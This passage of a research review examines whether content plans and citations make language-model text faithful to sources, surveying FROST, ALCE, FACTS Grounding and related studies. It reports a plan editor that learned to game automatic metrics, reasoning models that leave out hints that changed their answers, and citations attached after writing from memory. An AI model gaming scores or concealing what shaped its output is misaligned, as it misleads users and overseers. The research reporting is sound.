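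This is probably because a sentence often contains more than the answer to its question. In the pulmonary vein example, the second sentence says that there are four main veins, two from each lung, and that they drain into the left atrium, but its question is only about which part of the heart they drain into. A passage can fully answer that question without mentioning the number of veins, so a reader who wants to verify a sentence needs a citation for the sentence itself.

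### Citations on unfamiliar questions

The team then tested the model that generates its questions, without further training, on ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. Two of its three parts, ASQA and ELI5, require long answers. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 has how and why questions from a Reddit forum. On 100 questions from these two parts, human raters found 88.11% of the planning model's cited sentences fully supported, compared with 76.51% for a ChatGPT pipeline from 2023.

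The automatic results also cover correctness, which is the share of the expected short answers or claims that a response contains. Citation F1 combines how fully the citations support the text with how few of them are irrelevant. For comparison, the table includes the results that *FineRef* reports on the same benchmark for GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model at the time.

| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
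|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.4 | 73.1 | 12.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 | 41.3 | 71.9 | 14.2 | 46.9 |
| Planned model | 33.8 | 77.8 | 5.2 | 60.9 |

*FineRef* (2026) shows that GPT-4 gave slightly more correct answers than ChatGPT but cited slightly less well. The planned model, with 3 billion parameters, cited better than either but answered less correctly. A sentence can repeat a passage accurately and cite it properly without answering the question. On QAMPARI, the third part of ALCE, where the answer is a list, the planned model also cited less well than a ChatGPT version that searched for passages while writing, scoring 10.8 against 14.9. Across all three parts, the planned model's average correctness was 17.3, compared with 24.4 for the standard ChatGPT pipeline.

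These comparisons don't show how much the plan contributed. The planned model was trained on thousands of answers with citations and received ten passages per question, while ChatGPT was given instructions, a few examples and five passages per question. A fair test of planning would need the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained on the same cited answers but without a plan. Fierro and colleagues tested such a model on AQuaMuSe, but their ALCE results do not include it. They suspected that training on answers with citations explained the planned model's advantage. On AQuaMuSe, plans of the kind used on ALCE added only 2.5 points in the human ratings, so most of the 11.6-point lead over ChatGPT probably came from something other than planning.

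## Do the claims for planning hold for today's language models?

In 2024, two other teams compared models with and without a plan on their own tasks. Both studies come largely from Google DeepMind, and Narayan gave feedback on one of them, so they are not fully independent of his work.

### Plans in conversation

A chatbot that answers from a document has to say only what the document supports (attribution), and its reply has to fit what the other person just said (specificity). Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a bot that recites the document word for word gets perfect attribution. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a plan helps a model achieve both.

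They trained T5, a small Google model, on conversations in which one person looks things up on Wikipedia for another. The model wrote a plan and then the reply. Some plans listed keywords, while others described the reply, such as its emotion and how closely it should stick to the evidence. In some versions a separate model edited the plan. It was trained to make plans resemble those behind the 30% of training replies with the highest automatic scores, whereas the drop step checks for support in the input.

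Three annotators judged each of 100 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, T5 scored 0.880 for attribution and 0.761 for specificity without a plan, and 0.873 and 0.770 with keyword plans. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.02, so the evaluation shows no clear effect of planning on either score.

Editing the plans mostly improved the automatic scores. For plans that combined keywords and descriptions, nine rounds of editing raised automatic attribution from 0.520 to 0.648, but human attribution fell from 0.837 to 0.813. For purely descriptive plans, both scores rose, but the replies became less specific. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the editor learned to exploit the metrics, which score short, bland replies highly. In one example, the unedited plan led to a reply that expressed uncertainty and then gave a fact about the length of iguanas. After editing, the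 reply was just "yes they can range in length including their tail".

This is a reason for caution about the 7-point gain that Fierro and colleagues got from filtering questions, which was also measured with an automatic score. But it is a weak test of planning in general, because the model had little to plan: it was given the relevant evidence and wrote short replies.

### Plans that guide a search

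Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, also used the plan to guide retrieval. They suspected that a model hallucinates when it needs a fact that is neither stored in its parameters nor given in its input. For example, Falcon 180B, without search, wrote that the author Lorrie Moore was born in Glasgow, Kentucky, rather than Glens Falls, New York.

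In their system, a large language model searches the web for a person or event, outlines the text paragraph by paragraph, turns each paragraph of the outline into questions, and searches again with those questions. In one version, the model then writes from the search results without the outline or the questions. In the other, it is also given the questions, with answers that a separate program has extracted from the results.

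The table gives the percentage of texts in which the retrieved material supports every sentence, according to an entailment classifier. The model is Google's text-unicorn-001.

| Subject | One search | One search, twice the results | Plan for searching only | Plan for searching and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 62.26 | 63.21 | 85.22 | 81.76 |
| People with Wikipedia pages | 63.79 | 58.65 | 76.54 | 69.96 |
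| Events with Wikipedia pages | 68.67 | 67.53 | 88.27 | 82.40 |
| News from August 2023 | 67.31 | 63.46 | 87.18 | 82.69 |

The scores were highest when the model used its plan only for searching and never saw it while writing. That comparison slightly favors the search-only version, because its texts were shorter and had fewer sentences that could fail. The advantage over a single search is much larger, and it did not come simply from fetching more results. The outline also mattered. When the model wrote its questions straight from the first search, without an outline, the score on news fell from 87.18 to 68.59, almost back to the level of one search.

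So planning helped here mainly by improving the input, whereas Narayan argues that the plan ties the text to its content while the model writes. With the smaller text-bison-001, showing the model the plan as it wrote barely helped on news (66.67, against 64.10 for one search), while the search-only plan reached 80.77. With the open model Mistral 7B, however, the plan for searching and writing did best (25.0), and the search-only plan (16.0) did worse than doubling the search results (20.3).

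One result bears on the drop step. When the program found no answer to a question, it normally left the question in the prompt with an instruction to skip it. Deleting such questions instead lowered the score from 82.69 to 76.92 on news and from 81.76 to 79.25 on researchers. If the question is missing from the prompt, the model may well write about the subject anyway, so it seems safer to tell the model to skip the question than to delete it.

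No human checked whether the sources supported these texts. Three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, compared 25 responses from each dataset for fluency and informativeness. They rated the planned texts more informative about 55% of the time and the unplanned ones about 18%, but they measured informativeness by the number of distinct, relevant facts, whether or not those facts were true.

### Plans on request

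Today's large models can write a plan when prompted, without special training. Narayan and four colleagues tried a similar approach in 2022, prompting a model to spell out the different sides of a question before answering it. The model had no documents to draw on, but its answers were comparable to those of systems that retrieved them.

The best recent test from outside Google is *Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (Zhao, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which large models wrote scientific reports with citations. Before each paragraph, the model stated the paragraph's purpose, such as comparing two methods, and gave a short reason. It also explained each citation, but only after writing the sentence that needed it. Every version of a report used the same retrieved material, so better search cannot explain the differences between versions.

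The table shows scores without and with these statements. Citation precision measures whether the cited sources support the claims, and recall measures whether the claims that need support have it. ScholarQA has 100 scientific questions, and the task in DeepScholar is to write the related-work sections of 63 papers.

| Model | ScholarQA precision | ScholarQA recall | DeepScholar precision | DeepScholar supported claims |
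|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.2 → 95.7 | 82.4 → 86.1 | 53.0 → 61.1 | 54.2 → 63.3 |
| Claude Opus | 89.6 → 95.1 | 79.6 → 86.0 | 56.6 → 60.1 | 57.6 → 61.1 |
| o3 | 89.4 → 89.9 | 63.4 → 66.9 | 39.1 → 27.2 | 40.2 → 34.3 |

Planning improved Gemini's and Claude's scores on every measure, though nobody checked or edited the plans. Planning only the purpose of each paragraph gave Gemini most of its gain on ScholarQA (95.2 and 85.6), while ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the report lowered its scores to 83.3 and 76.1. The content of the plan evidently matters more than writing something before the report.

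OpenAI's o3 got much worse on DeepScholar. Zhao and colleagues looked at 20 of its claims and found that nearly 60% combined information from the retrieved snippets with information from the model's memory, which a statement of purpose does not forbid.

These results are better evidence for planning alone than FROST's, which showed almost no gain without the drop step. They still depend on language models as judges, and the models date from 2025. The plans also differ from FROST's entity chains. A plan such as "This paragraph compares two methods" makes no claim about the world, so it has little room for the false names or dates that an entity chain can contain.

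### How often do models still add unsupported claims?

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, asks models to respond to a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if any claim lacks support. It also fails if it evades the request, so a model can't score well with a safe but empty answer.

In the December 2025 results of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time. GPT-5 passed 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. So roughly a quarter of the best model's answers contained an unsupported claim or failed to address the request. The share of individual claims without support must be considerably smaller, since one unsupported claim makes even a long answer fail.

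The judges are two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that humans had also rated, their F1 scores for spotting unsupported answers were only 0.46 and 0.50, where 1 would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. The percentages are therefore rough. Stronger models have come out since, but developers still use the test. *Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of frontier models, includes it among its factuality benchmarks.

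The rule against evasion matters for planning because deleting items from a plan can raise faithfulness by making the text say less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measures this with Formula 1 and weather data for which all the relevant facts are known. On one multilingual benchmark, the frontier model with the highest share of supported claims mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts, and the ranking of the models changed when coverage was also scored. Any test of the drop step on current models would need to measure coverage as well as faithfulness.

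### Errors that a plan check cannot catch

All these scores measure whether the source supports the text, not whether the text is true. A drop step would leave a newspaper's error in the plan, because it checks the plan only against the article that contains the error. Comparing several sources may expose the mistake.

When there is no document, there is nothing to check a plan against. Adam Kalai and three co-authors focus mainly on this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). They begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A birthday that appears only once in the training data is hard for a model to distinguish from any other plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

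Tests then encourage the model to keep guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and his co-authors propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

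p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

On the search part of the FACTS suite, Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined to answer 22.2% of the questions and got 8.0% wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% and got 11.8% wrong. Although Gemini gave more wrong answers, it leads by 14 points on accuracy (83.8 to 69.8), which counts toward the suite's main score. The lead falls to about 7 points on an F1 score that also considers accuracy on the questions attempted. *Thomson* describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal" under the similar score used by SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall from memory.

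Planning does not change these incentives. In training, FROST scored better when it guessed a footballer's first name than when it omitted it. The drop step overrides that habit by leaving out a single item, which lowered its ROUGE score, much as Kalai and his co-authors would predict. The instruction to skip an unanswerable question does the same for a whole topic. Kalai's account fits document-based errors less well, since models still make unsupported guesses on FACTS Grounding, which gives no credit for them.

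A checked plan is thus most useful when the source is reliable and the error appears in the plan, like Leahy's invented first name. If the error appears only after planning, like the "undisclosed fee" in the same story, someone has to check the finished sentences. If neither the documents nor the model can answer a question, the system needs to search again or report that it has no answer.

### Does the plan show how the text came about?

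Narayan called planned systems "inspectable". A reader can inspect the plan, but the plan may not show how the model arrived at its text.

For Narayan's trained models, there is good evidence that the plan reveals part of what determines the text, because editing the plan changes the text. Deleting "Liam" and "two" from the Walsall chain removed both from the summary. Such edits directly test the plan's effect on the text, and a plausible explanation written after the fact provides no such evidence. The text can still depart from the plan, as when "Anna Pavlovna" became "Anna Petrovna". The plan also doesn't show why the model included a particular item, such as "Liam", in it.

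The reasoning that current models write before an answer resembles a plan, but it can look sensible and still leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

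A plan that a model writes on request may leave out just as much. Gemini's better citation scores suggest that its stated purposes had some effect, but they don't establish that each paragraph followed from the purpose written above it. One could test this by changing a purpose and checking whether the paragraph changes with it.

Models can also plan without writing out a plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Features associated with "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

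This is the same kind of evidence as an edited entity chain, because in both cases changing the plan changes the text. But only researchers with tools for reading the network's internal activity could see the plan to use "rabbit". Planning a couplet doesn't show that models plan whole reports this way. It does mean that a written plan need not be the only one, and a model that writes an entity chain may have made other decisions that the chain doesn't mention.

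### Did the model use the passage it cites?

Citations raise the same problem. A model may write a sentence from memory and then look for a passage that supports it. A reader can use the passage to verify the claim, even though the model didn't use it to write the sentence.

Jonas Wallat and colleagues made this distinction in their 2024 paper *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to write from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on the passage. This sense of "faithful" differs from the one used for summaries. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

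A reader who only wants to check a claim may not care whether the model relied on the cited source or wrote from memory, but the difference matters when sources change. If a newspaper corrects an article, a model that relied on the article should change its answer, while one that wrote from memory will repeat the old claim and may cite the corrected article for it. None of the citation scores discussed so far, for Fierro's model or for Gemini, measures this difference.

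Copied questions are slightly stronger evidence, because a question taken from a passage shows that the passage shaped the plan. But the model could still answer the question from memory. A direct test would change the fact in the passage, keep the question, and check whether the answer changes to match.

The citation explanations that Zhao and colleagues collected need particular caution, since the models wrote each one after the sentence it explains. In a study with 20 participants, readers who saw the models' stated purposes for the citations were more confident that they knew what they would find in a cited paper, averaging 4.46 out of 5, against 3.62 for readers who did not see them. The study did not test whether the readers were right.

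### Narayan since 2024

As of November 2025, the dblp bibliography listed no paper by Narayan later than 2024. The entries for 2024 are the work on citations, the conference version of μPLAN, and a paper on planning stories across languages with large language models, first released as a preprint in 2022. Because dblp doesn't cover unpublished work inside a company, it can't show whether he still works on planning.

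*Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025) lists Narayan as one of four program chairs, with Google DeepMind as his affiliation. The chairs' preface mentions "AI alignment" only as the subject of a keynote. Narayan gives no view on AI alignment or the risks of AI on his homepage or in the abstract of his 2022 talk on planning.
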